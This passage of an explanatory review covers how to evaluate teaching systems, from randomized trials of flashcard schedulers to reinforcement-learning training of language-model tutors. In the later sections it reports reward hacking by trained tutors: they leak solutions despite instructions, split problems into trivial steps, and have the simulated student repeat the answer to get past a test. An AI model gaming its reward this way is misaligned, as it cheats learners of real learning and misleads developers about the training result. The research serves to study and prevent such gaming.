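Tabibian and colleagues faced these limits when they used Duolingo's logs to evaluate MEMORIZE, a scheduler that has learners review a word more often as their predicted chance of forgetting it rises. They write that they "cannot intervene and determine what would have happened" if learners had followed it, so they looked for learners whose reviews happened to resemble its schedule and compared them with learners who had the same sequence of successes and failures but reviewed at other times. Among people who failed a word twice and then recalled it twice, those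 whose reviews were closest to MEMORIZE's schedule forgot at about an eighth of the rate of those closest to a uniform schedule.

That is a huge difference, but much of it may come from how the comparison was made. The forgetting rate divides by the time since the previous review, so a longer gap gives a lower rate even when the results are the same. People who can recall a word after a long gap may also have better memories to begin with. The team suggested large-scale experiments as a next step.

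### Choosing at random

Random assignment removes the head start. If a coin toss decides whether each learner gets answer A or B, the two groups will on average be equally keen, know the same amount of French and have equally good memories, even if nobody has measured these things.

Schmucker and colleagues randomized the help students received after a wrong answer on CK-12, a free American site for school science. The system chose a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or another form of help, and the student tried again. It gave help more than 23.8 million times to about a million students. The help was automatic, so the results didn't depend on who asked for it.

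On one biology question, 77% of students answered correctly on their second try after reading a paragraph, 69% after a hint about the prefix "mono-", and 31% with no help. Students who got the hint had a higher estimated ability over the whole session than those who got the paragraph (0.20 against 0.09), but the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be chance. Across the biology questions, how much the help improved the second try was almost uncorrelated with success on the next question (0.04). Because every outcome came from the same session, the experiment can't show what students remembered two weeks later.

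Random assignment also can't stop different kinds of learners from dropping out of each version, which can bias the comparison. The geography system assigned learners to its four versions at random, but among those who answered at least three of the evaluation questions, learners in one version had started with above-average knowledge and learners in another with below-average knowledge. Schmucker and colleagues analysed only sessions with at least five questions, which could introduce a similar bias if some hints made students give up early.

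Missing tests can hide even a large effect. Suppose 70% of learners in each group take the test, and of those, 60% remember *avocat* after B and 50% after A. Recall across the whole B group could then be anywhere from 42%, if nobody who skipped the test remembers the word, to 72%, if they all do. The range for A is 35% to 65%. These ranges overlap, so without an assumption about the missing learners, A could be better. The analysis should therefore include everyone who received an explanation, and the developer should report how many took the test.

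The time of the test also needs to be random, or at least fixed in advance. Otherwise the scheduler will again test well-taught words later than badly taught ones. With random delays of, say, 3, 7, 14 and 30 days, a developer could measure the forgetting curve instead of assuming it. Each learner should get only one of these tests per word, because a test is also practice and would affect the next result.

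Papoušek and colleagues used a version of this idea. The first question on a map, and every tenth question after it, was an open question about a randomly chosen place, regardless of what the adaptive algorithm would have picked. Pelánek and colleagues argue that a few random questions may hardly affect the learner's experience. However, the random questions on the maps came at fixed points in the practice, and 80% of all answers came in a learner's first session, so they allowed a fair comparison of the versions, but mostly over periods of minutes.

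The first of the random questions came before the algorithm could influence anything, so it also served as a pretest, a test given before teaching. A pretest shows who already knows the answer and makes comparisons more precise. Without random assignment, it can correct for differences in prior knowledge, but not for differences in motivation or later study. A pretest would also be awkward in a chat, because someone who asks what *avocat* means probably doesn't want a quiz first.

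### Reweighting an old log

Assignment doesn't have to be fifty-fifty. If the system chose each explanation with a known probability, called the propensity, a developer can correct for unequal chances by giving more weight to rarer choices. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard formula for inverse-propensity weighting:

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

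Here $x_i$ is what the system knew about learner $i$, $y_i$ is the explanation it gave, and $r_i$ is 1 if the learner remembered. The old assistant chose that explanation with probability $\pi_0$, and the new assistant being evaluated would choose it with probability $\pi$.

In the example with 200 learners, the old assistant gave B to keen learners with probability 0.8 and to casual learners with probability 0.2. To evaluate a new assistant that always gives B, each keen learner who got B counts $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times and each casual one counts $1/0.2 = 5$ times. The estimate is

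$$\frac{64 \times 1.25 + 8 \times 5}{200} = \frac{120}{200} = 60\%$$

The same calculation for an assistant that always gives A is $(14 \times 5 + 24 \times 1.25)/200 = 50\%$. The 34-point gap in the raw log has shrunk to the true effect of 10 points.

This works because the system made the choice and recorded the probability. If learners choose for themselves, for instance by asking for a longer answer, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, and anything the estimate leaves out can bias the result.

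Small probabilities also make estimates unreliable. If only one casual learner in 100 got B, that person would count 100 times, and the estimate for all casual learners would be either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that person remembered. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when data are scarce, leaving out a rarely tried option can reduce the total error, even though it biases the estimate. A language model is unlikely to write exactly the same explanation twice, so randomising between a few teaching styles would be more practical than weighting individual texts.

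Weighting fails completely when the old system never tried an option. Suppose it had never given B to casual learners. The estimate for always giving B would then include only the keen ones:

$$\frac{64 \times 1.25}{200} = 40\%$$

The estimate for A would still be 50%, so the better explanation would now look worse. The missing 20 points are the 40% recall that casual learners would have had after B, multiplied by their share of all learners (one half). Sachdeva and colleagues prove the general result that, when rewards can't be negative, the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward from the untried options. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because such a log contains "no information about the reward" of those options (*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, 2022).

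The scheduler that aims for 90% recall leaves the same gap in its log. It always tests A after 3.0 days and B after 1.5, so there are no seven-day tests to give more weight to.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle options that the old system never tried. A developer can forbid them, but then the assistant can never adopt a new way of explaining. A developer can instead use a model to predict the missing rewards, but those predictions are again open to the Lucas critique. Or a developer can allow untried options but limit how often the new system may choose them, which worked particularly well in their experiments. This limit resembles the KL penalty in assistant training, which also keeps the new assistant close to an old one. A developer who wanted to move further from the old system would have to try the new explanations on some learners first.

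## Does optimising against outcome models help real learners?

Several teams have used an outcome model to choose what people practise and compared the results with those of simpler rules. These models select the next word or problem, and sometimes when it appears, but they don't write explanations. The most careful experiment found a large benefit that was still there a month later. Others measured whether people came back to an app, or tested them only at the end of the teaching.

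### A semester of Spanish

In *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*, Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) gave 179 eighth-graders near Denver a flashcard program for a semester of Spanish. The course covered 221 items in ten chapters, about one a week. Students spent three class sessions of 20 to 30 minutes on each chapter. In each session they practised the new items until they had translated every one correctly, then used the remaining time for review.

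Three schedulers took turns choosing the review items. The massed scheduler chose items from the current chapter, which was mostly what students had reviewed with their earlier software. The generic scheduler chose items from the previous chapter, which gave a gap of about a week. The personalised scheduler used DASH, the memory model that adds up ability, difficulty and study history. It chose items whose predicted chance of recall was closest to one third, the threshold that had worked best in simulations.

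For each student, the team randomly assigned a third of each chapter's items to each scheduler. Every student learned under all three, so no scheduler could benefit from having keener students. The number of reviews was also practically equal across schedulers.

| Scheduler | Reviews per item | Average days between reviews | Forgetting between the two exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massed | 8.03 | 0.12 | 18.1% |
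| Generic | 8.05 | 1.69 | 17.1% |
| Personalised | 8.03 | 4.70 | 15.7% |

Students took one exam at the end of the semester and another 28 days later, after the break. Each exam covered half the items, and neither gave feedback. On the second exam, scores on the personalised scheduler's items were 16.5% higher than on the massed scheduler's and 10.0% higher than on the generic scheduler's. These are relative differences, so a gain of 16.5% would raise a score of 50% to about 58%. The values of Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, were 1.42 and 0.88 respectively. On the first exam the advantages were smaller, at 12.4% and 8.3%, so a reward based on that exam would have ranked the personalised scheduler first but understated its later advantage.

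This is an impressive result for about 30 minutes a week, roughly a tenth of the time students spent on the course. Most of the benefit was for the early chapters, which students had the most time to review.

It is less clear whether the benefit came from predicting each student's memory. The personalised scheduler also left much longer gaps between reviews, and it was the only one that could go back more than one chapter. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of this wider spacing. They doubt that reviewing old material indiscriminately would work as well, because students have time to review only a small part of it. A fourth scheduler that picked old items at random would have tested this.

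### Duolingo's 12%

Duolingo ran much larger experiments with half-life regression, its model for predicting recall from practice history, but these measured whether students came back rather than what they remembered. The "daily retention" that Settles and Meeder report is the share of students who did an activity and returned the next day to do it again.

In the first experiment, Duolingo randomly assigned just under a million students to half-life regression or the old Leitner rule for six weeks. The assigned method set their strength meters and ranked the words in their practice sessions. Half-life regression raised the rate at which students returned for any activity by 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, and lowered the rate at which they returned for practice sessions by 7.3%.

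Settles and Meeder saw the drop in practice as a good sign. Many students had said they practised just to keep their meters full, and better meters may have spared them some pointless reviews. But students who practise less may forget more, and only a memory test could have shown whether these students did.

The 12% improvement in the paper's abstract comes from the second experiment, which ran for two weeks with 3.3 million students. It compared half-life regression with and without its word weights. Removing the weights raised return for any activity by 12.0%, for lessons by 1.7% and for practice by 9.5%. The 12% is therefore a gain over an earlier version of the same model. Duolingo didn't compare the new version directly with the Leitner rule.

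The two versions had predicted recall almost equally well on old logs, so the logs gave no warning that users would respond so differently.

### Questions for a driving test

Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more*, did measure memory. Their trial included about 50,700 adults, nearly all in Germany, who used an app to study for the written driving test between December 2019 and July 2020. Learners decided when to study and for how long, and the app chose the questions in one of three ways:

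- The random group got questions at random.
- The difficulty group got them in a repeating order, with the easier ones first.
- The "select" group got every question once, with the easier ones first, and then the questions that a memory model predicted they were most likely to have forgotten.

The select algorithm adapts MEMORIZE, the scheduler that Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, derived mathematically. They give forgetting a cost and reviewing a cost, and look for the review rate $u$ that keeps the total low over time:

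$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,u^2$$

Here $m$ is the predicted chance of recall and $q$ sets how costly reviews are. For this total, the best review rate turns out to be simple:

$$u^* = \frac{1-m}{\sqrt{q}}$$

For example, if time is in days and $q$ is 4, a word with a 90% chance of recall gets a review every 20 days on average, and a word with a 50% chance gets one every four days. In the driving app, learners chose their own study times, so the app used the same expression to rank questions within a session instead.

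MEMORIZE had only been compared with other schedules in Duolingo's old logs. Tabibian and colleagues also looked at 322 learners with many review histories each, and found that the same person tended to forget more slowly when their reviews happened to follow MEMORIZE more closely. This makes differences between people a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, because nobody had assigned the schedules.

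In the driving-test trial, the forgetting rate in the select group was typically about 48% lower than in the random group and 40% lower than in the difficulty group. Half-life is inversely proportional to the forgetting rate, so a rate 40% lower means a half-life about 67% longer, close to the 69% in the paper's abstract. The advantage also seemed to grow with the number of reviews.

However, these figures cover only 11,481 learners. Upadhyay and colleagues excluded 6,774 people who had reinstalled the app and landed in a different group, or had installed it on several devices. They also excluded 32,445 who had used it for less than two days, because they didn't expect any algorithm to help people who were cramming. The second exclusion is reasonable, but people in the select group were more likely to quit in the first two days. The analysis kept about 15% of the select group, 17% of the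 random group and 22% of the difficulty group. Dropout may therefore account for part of the advantage.

The outcome is also less direct than an exam, because the team didn't test learners after a fixed time but calculated forgetting rates from their last reviews in the app. As in the study of Duolingo's logs, these rates depend on the time since the previous review, which the select algorithm influences. The team compared questions with similar numbers of reviews over similar periods, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The learners' results on the real driving test would have been more convincing.

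People in the select group were also about 51% more likely than those in the random group to return to the app within four to seven days. For the difficulty group the figure was 48%, so return rates would barely have distinguished it from the select group, even though its learners forgot much faster.

### Policies trained on learning gains

The schedulers above follow rules that researchers wrote or derived. Reinforcement learning can instead search for the rule whose choices of activity lead to the most reward.

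The idea is almost as old as computerised teaching. Richard Smallwood tested an early version on students for his 1962 dissertation. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson used a model in which each German word was either not learned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. He optimised for retention, with a reward equal to the number of words students had permanently learned by the end, as measured by a delayed test.

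By 2019, more than half of the studies comparing such policies with simpler ones on real learners had found a significant advantage. Policies did best when researchers constrained them with theories from psychology, and worse when they relied on data alone. The count is encouraging, but the studies used different subjects, tests and comparison groups, and a random order of activities is easier to beat than a good teacher's plan. Some claimed advantages also cover more than learning. The system in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* compared favourably with two other strategies when its developers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout together.

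A recent classroom trial shows how uncertain the benefit can be even with a lot of data. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, studied a university probability tutor called Pyrenees. For each practice problem, a student can solve it alone, study a worked solution or solve it together with the tutor. The team trained a policy to choose among these options using the logs of 2,716 students from 13 semesters. The reward was the normalised learning gain, which is the improvement from the first test to the last divided by the room for improvement:

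$$\frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

The training method, conservative Q-learning, estimates the reward that will follow each option in a given situation. It lowers the estimates for options that rarely appear in the logs, since there is little evidence about them. In class, students chose an option first, and the policy overrode their choice if it selected a different one.

The trial compared this policy with random assignment and with a policy that imitated earlier students. The imitating policy learned from only 244 students who had chosen their own options, and gave more weight to those with higher learning gains. A student whose gain was one standard deviation above average got a weight of 0.95, and a student whose gain was one standard deviation below got 0.05.

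| | Random assignment | Trained on learning gains | Imitating students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 27 | 27 | 26 |
| Final test score | 84.6% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| Normalised learning gain | 0.331 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Hours with the tutor | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Student choices that the policy overrode | – | 66.7% | 28.2% |

The policy trained on learning gains led to practically the same final score as random assignment. The average normalised gain was higher with the policy, but Islam doesn't report a statistical test of the difference, and a few students may account for much of it. The lowest gain in the random group was −3, which a student would get by falling from 95% to 80%. In a group of 27, one gain of −3 instead of 0 lowers the average by 0.11, and the gap between the groups was 0.15. Such large negative gains would also have distorted the reward during training.

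The policy may have saved time. Its students finished about 20 minutes sooner than the random group, probably because it gave them worked solutions for 77% of the problems. But time was not part of the reward, and students may learn less from a worked solution than from solving the same problem themselves.

The imitating policy had the best average on every learning measure, though the evidence for it is also weak. No learning measure differed significantly across the three groups. When the imitating policy was compared with the policy trained on gains, only the final score adjusted for the first test was significantly higher, and only on a one-sided comparison (*p* = 0.048). Eleven students in the random group came from the previous year's course, and nobody took a delayed test. The trial therefore can't show that imitation is better, but it shows that training on data from ten times as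 many students didn't guarantee better teaching.

Earlier results with this tutor were more positive. Islam reports that in a study by Hostetter and colleagues, a policy that was trained the same way and also overrode students' choices significantly outperformed both random assignment and free choice.

### Why a winning policy can lose

A policy can be the best possible one for a simulated learner and still be a poor one for people. Suppose an app has room for ten words in a session today and ten in a session next week, and learners take a test two weeks after that. The app could teach twenty words once each, or ten words twice. Three learner models give different predictions of how many words people will get right:

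| Learner model | Twenty words once | Ten words twice |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Exponential forgetting | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Power-law forgetting | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The first model resembles standard Bayesian knowledge tracing, with a 50% chance of mastering a word at each practice. The other two assume a half-life of 7 days after one session and 28 days after two. A developer who relied on the first model would teach twenty words, and if real learners forgot exponentially, they would remember about half as many as they could have.

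The same problem affects policies that are mathematically proven to be optimal. MEMORIZE is optimal only if memory works as its model assumes. In that model, a successful review slows forgetting by the same factor however soon it comes after the last one. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory studies contradict this, since reviewing something that is still in short-term memory doesn't improve long-term retention. They kept the assumption partly because dropping it would make the mathematics very difficult, and partly because doing so didn't improve predictions on Duolingo's data.

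Optimisation can also make small errors matter more. Suppose three ways of teaching have the same true learning gain of 0.50, but noisy data lead the model to estimate 0.44, 0.50 and 0.59. The policy will choose the third because its predicted gain is 0.59, but students will gain only 0.50. With hundreds of options, the highest estimate is likely to be even further above the true gain. This is one reason conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates for rare options.

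Developers can catch some of these failures before involving students by running each candidate policy under several learner models. The three rows in the example show that the choice of policy depends mainly on whether people forget, so a small experiment on forgetting would be more useful than further training on the first model. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer checked the Spanish course's threshold this way before the course began, simulating review schedules under two theories of memory with a range of settings. Reviewing the items closest to a one-third chance of recall worked almost as well as the best possible schedule.

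Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. Half-life regression, DASH and FSRS all ignore how a word was explained, so a developer could test an assistant with all three and wrongly conclude that its explanations make no difference.

### From schedulers to assistants

An assistant could use the scheduling results fairly directly. If a learner asked about *avocat* last week, the assistant could use a memory model to choose when to bring the word up again. The Spanish experiment suggests that well-timed reviews would help people remember, provided they are willing to do them. The students in that experiment reviewed during class, but someone who opens a chat to plan a trip may not want to answer a vocabulary question first.

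The Spanish experiment's design would also be useful for testing explanations. An assistant could teach a learner half of their new French words, chosen at random, by giving a translation and the other half by asking for a guess. Other learners would get the opposite assignment. Comparing the two methods within each learner would remove much of the noise that comes from comparing different people. The methods could still affect each other, since a learner who gets used to guessing may start guessing for every word.

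However, none of these experiments shows that an outcome model can choose good explanations. The schedulers and tutors repeatedly chose from a limited set of options. For example, students in the Spanish course produced 597,990 practice answers on 221 items, or about 2,700 per item. An assistant rarely repeats an explanation word for word, so it would have to learn which features of an explanation help. Its training would also search far more options than a scheduler has, which gives it more chances to find one that the outcome model overrates.

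## What happens when language models are trained on learning outcomes?

Three published methods train language models to tutor by rewarding some estimate of what the student learned. In all three, the student was another language model, and each method raised the estimate it rewarded. The methods differ mainly in what the student can see during the test, which affects whether the tutor can increase its reward by giving away the answer.

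### Rewarding the next correct reply

*Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a maths tutor's next message, using the MathDial conversations between human tutors and simulated students. At each point in a conversation, the researchers collected four possible messages: the human tutor's, one from GPT-4o and one from each of two small Llama models.

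Each message got two marks. LLMKT, a knowledge tracing model that reads the conversation, predicted the chance $y$ that the student's next reply would be correct. GPT-4o marked the teaching from 1 to 10, using a rubric that covered accuracy, progress and guidance, such as locating the mistake and withholding the final answer. With that mark rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, the message's score was

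$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\,r$$

The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which weights the two marks equally. Any two messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 became a chosen and a rejected answer for DPO. This produced 9,662 training pairs and required no human preference labels. The team first fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's messages and then applied DPO.

In one test conversation, a student is working on a problem in which Chloe buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars a half dozen. The student has forgotten to subtract what Chloe paid. The human tutor pointed this out and said to try again, and LLMKT predicted a 33% chance of a correct reply. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which raised the predicted chance to 59%. The trained tutor asked what 50 divided by 2 is, which raised it to 84%. GPT-4o's message and the trained tutor's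 both got full marks on the rubric, so the training formula would favour the trained tutor's easier question, scoring it 0.92 against 0.80 for GPT-4o's.

Across the test set, the average predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.65 for the trained tutor, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. On the rubric, the trained tutor scored about the same as GPT-4o (9.37 and 9.40). But LLMKT produced both the training signal and these predictions, so the 0.65 shows that the tutor learned to raise LLMKT's predictions. According to the team, it did so mainly by setting smaller, more concrete tasks. That can be good teaching, and many of the tasks needed more than arithmetic. But a student can correctly divide 50 by 2 without knowing why the division is needed.

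Two university students also ranked the messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply. The trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75 against 2.13 for GPT-4o. But the two students' rankings were almost unrelated to each other (a Kendall's τ of 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match) and to LLMKT's predictions (0.08), so they provide little evidence that LLMKT can predict which of two messages will help. Huang and colleagues also found that LLMKT was less accurate on real students' replies than on simulated ones.

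*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar reward outside tutoring. A simulator predicts the probability that a person will make the correct decision after reading an explanation, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.12, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69, so training concentrates on the explanations after which people are most likely to decide wrongly. People decide right after reading the explanation, so this reward doesn't measure retention either.

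### Rewarding a solved problem

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) describes TutorRL, a method that rewards a tutor model for whole conversations rather than single replies. A question can therefore be rewarded even if it becomes useful only three messages later. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. The student model could solve each of the 10,000 training problems sometimes but not reliably.

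For each problem, the tutor and the student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns. After each one, the student tried the problem several times. The share of correct answers, $r_{\text{sol}}$, was the outcome part of the reward. A judge model also read the conversation and gave four verdicts, two on whether the tutor had leaked the solution and two on whether it had been helpful. The judge's part, $r_{\text{ped}}$, was 1 if all four were favourable and 0 otherwise. The full reward was

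$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

so an unfavourable verdict cost the tutor a penalty of $\lambda$. Training then made the tutor's messages more likely if they came from conversations that scored above the average of their group of eight, and less likely if they came from the others.

The student took this test on the problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still in view, so if the tutor had stated the answer, the student only had to copy it. Suppose good guidance enables the student to solve the problem in 60% of attempts, while stating the answer raises this to 100% but fails the judge. The rewards are 0.6 for guiding and $1-\lambda$ for telling, so guiding has the higher reward only if the penalty $\lambda$ is above 0.4. On a harder problem, where good guidance works only 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be above 0.8, so no single penalty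 works equally well on every problem.

The table gives results on 500 new problems. The middle column is the rise in the student's success rate from before the conversation to after it.

| Tutor | Rise in success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
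| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

The tutor trained with no penalty had the highest success rate in the table and gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, despite instructions not to. Some tutors trained with a low penalty also broke the solution into fragments such as "2+3=?", which left the student almost nothing to work out. Raising the penalty reduced leaks overall, but a penalty of 1.0 led to more leaks (18.4%) than one of 0.75, so a developer would have to find a good setting by trial and error.

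The last row is a reason to keep some kind of test in the reward. Training on the judge's verdicts alone produced the tutor that leaked least, but its students improved less than the untrained tutor's. Part of that difference must come from the untrained tutor's leaks, which raised its students' scores without teaching them anything.

Some later training methods include no test. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), a judge model gives a conversation one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity or managing cognitive load. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated student with an explicit record of which pieces of knowledge it has mastered, and updates the record during the conversation. But the reward is a judge's marks for eight aspects of the teaching, which don't include growth in mastery. The average mark, given by a separate judge model, rose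 from 69.1 to 84.2. A lesson that looks excellent but teaches nothing would score well under either reward, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* found highly rated explanations that gave people no advantage over working alone.

### Hiding the tutor's words

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test so that telling students the answer would no longer raise the score. The title refers to the trade-off between leaving a student stuck and helping so much that the student learns nothing because the tutor did the work. The paper's recipe, EDUARDO, makes three changes to TutorRL.

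The student takes the test on a new problem. For example, if the tutor has helped it find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The method is the same, but the answer changes from 53 to 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants and then solved each one without seeing its earlier answer. The team kept a variant only if the two answers matched and the student model found it about as hard as the original. The finished set has 8,671 pairs of problems.

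The team also replaced every message from the tutor with the word "(hidden)" before the test. The student could see only its own messages, so the tutor had to get the student to write down reasoning it could reuse.

The reward is the normalised learning gain used to train the Pyrenees tutor, with a different rule for students who get worse. Before any teaching, the student tries the new problem 16 times, which gives a success rate $p_{\text{pre}}$. After the conversation it tries another 16 times, which gives $p_{\text{post}}$. The gain is

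$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} & \text{if } p_{\text{post}} > p_{\text{pre}} \\[2ex] p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The student solved the 34,034 problem in 3 of its 16 attempts before teaching. If it solved 9 of 16 afterwards, it would have gained 6 of the 13 successes still available, so $\Delta$ would be 6/13, or about 0.46. When the student gets worse, the change is not divided, which avoids extreme values. A fall from 95% to 80% therefore counts as −0.15 instead of −3.

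Finally, two pass-or-fail checks replaced TutorRL's adjustable penalty. A judge model checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor didn't give away the solution. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2 however much the student gained. The tutor fails the second check if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, even in a question.

The recipe also gives less weight to gains when the tutor's messages are too long. If every message ran to 300 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), twice the allowed length, a gain would count half as much.

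The team used the same settings to train four tutors, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The largest raised the student's average gain from 0.22 to 0.29, and handed over the solution in 9% of conversations both before and after training. A TutorRL model in the same test handed it over in 83%, compared with 93% for the model it was built from. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower leak rates that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported, because the judges and the set-up of the conversations were different.

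### The ablation

Macina and colleagues tested which changes mattered by retraining the smallest tutor with one part of the training method left out each time, a technique called ablation. The last column shows how often an automated model of teaching quality rated the tutor's message above the one a human teacher wrote at the same point in a MathDial conversation.

| Version of the tutor | Simulated gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to the human teacher |
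|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | +0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The differences in simulated gain between versions were well within the margin of error, so a developer who looked only at the reward for learning couldn't have told the tutors apart. But the tutor trained without the gates gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, about twice as often as the tutor trained with them.

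The new test removed the advantage of giving away the solution but didn't penalize it. The student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it, so training didn't discourage the tutor's existing habit of giving solutions away. Much of the gain didn't depend on good tutoring. Tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, apparently because the student benefits from seeing its own earlier attempt at a similar problem.

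Hiding the tutor's words also left a loophole. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the tutor's words counted as the student's own. The correctness gate now rejects this.

The 13% in the third row is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Each version in the ablation was also trained only once, using the smallest model, and another run might give different figures. But the gap between 31% and 61% is too large to come from the choice of test problems, and it fits the explanation that telling no longer lowered the tutor's reward.

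People may learn less from copying a solution than from working it out. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had worked with AI help later solved fewer problems alone than a control group did. If copying does teach people less, testing real learners would by itself penalise handing over solutions, and the gates would matter less. The simulated student learned as much from copying as from working solutions out, so testing it couldn't provide that penalty.

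### What the tutor started and stopped doing

Macina and colleagues also examined how training changed the largest tutor's teaching. They started conversations from 100 moments in real tutoring sessions and had a language model sort the tutor's messages into 13 kinds of teaching move. The table shows some of these moves as a share of the total.

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
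| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Prompting for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one conversation, the student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained tutor explained that Katie's sequence was arithmetic because it kept adding 2, while Tom's kept multiplying by 2. The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student gave the explanation.

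The trained tutor explained less and supplied fewer answers, as the gates required. The rise in prompting for justification is more interesting because the reward does not include it directly, and the tutor could have stayed within the rules by giving hints or analogies. Asking for reasons probably earned more reward because it made the student write out reasoning that stayed visible in the test. The tutor's instructions had strongly hinted at this approach by saying that students remember best what they work out and put into their own words. But the untrained model had the same plain prompt in this comparison, so training did increase the behaviour.

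The tutor completely stopped asking the student to work independently. Good tutors withdraw their help as a student improves, which takes more time at first but helps the student with later problems. In this training, each conversation covered one problem and the test came straight afterwards, so there were no later problems. Reinforcement learning can only favour habits whose benefits appear before the reward is calculated, so this training also wouldn't reward a tutor for returning to a topic a week later, even though well-spaced reviews produced the largest benefit in the Spanish course.

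Encouragement stayed rare because the simulated student didn't need any. A person who is only asked questions might give up, and the reward can't measure that.

Prompting alone also produced some of the improvement. Under a plain prompt, the largest EDUARDO tutor scored 0.96 for supporting the student's reasoning, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models. When the prompt stated the marking criteria, the other models scored 0.92 to 0.98 on the same measure. They also scored 0.79 to 0.92 for pushing for rigour, above EDUARDO's 0.67. For a developer who has a strong model and a good description of teaching, the case for outcome training depends on whether it finds something the description leaves out. The shift towards justification is only a modest example of such a finding, because expert-written criteria led the other models to a similar mix of teaching moves.

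### How closely simulated students resemble people

These results are useful only if teaching that works on a simulated student also works on a person. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones, using about 1,900 maths conversations between human tutors and middle-school students on the platform Eedi. They gave a model a conversation up to some point, had it write the student's next message, and compared that message with what the student actually wrote.

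The simplest method was to instruct GPT-4.1 to act like a student, using a prompt adapted from TutorRL's. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real students' messages, then used DPO to make its messages more realistic. As a rough upper limit for prompting, they gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation it was supposed to predict.

| Simulated student | Same type of message | Right or wrong like the real student | Same mistake |
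|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the conversation | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on real students | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama, with DPO as well | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The last column covers only the cases where the real student made a mistake, and the prompted model almost never made the same one. Its 59% in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because the prompted models and the real students both mostly gave correct answers.

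Real students also wrote in a different style from the prompted models, using about four words per message. When a tutor suggested entering the answer, one student replied "yes", while a prompted model thanked the tutor and named the option it would enter. The fine-tuned models sounded more like real students, but their messages were even shorter than the real ones and varied too little from one student to another.

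Predicting a student's exact next message is hard, and nobody knows how well even a perfect simulator could do, because the same student might answer differently on another day. A tutor in training might still learn from a simulator that makes realistic mistakes at realistic rates, even if it mispredicts individual students. But the prompted models also asked for information too often, answered correctly too often and rarely wandered off topic. A tutor trained with these simulated students would get little practice helping confused or bored ones.

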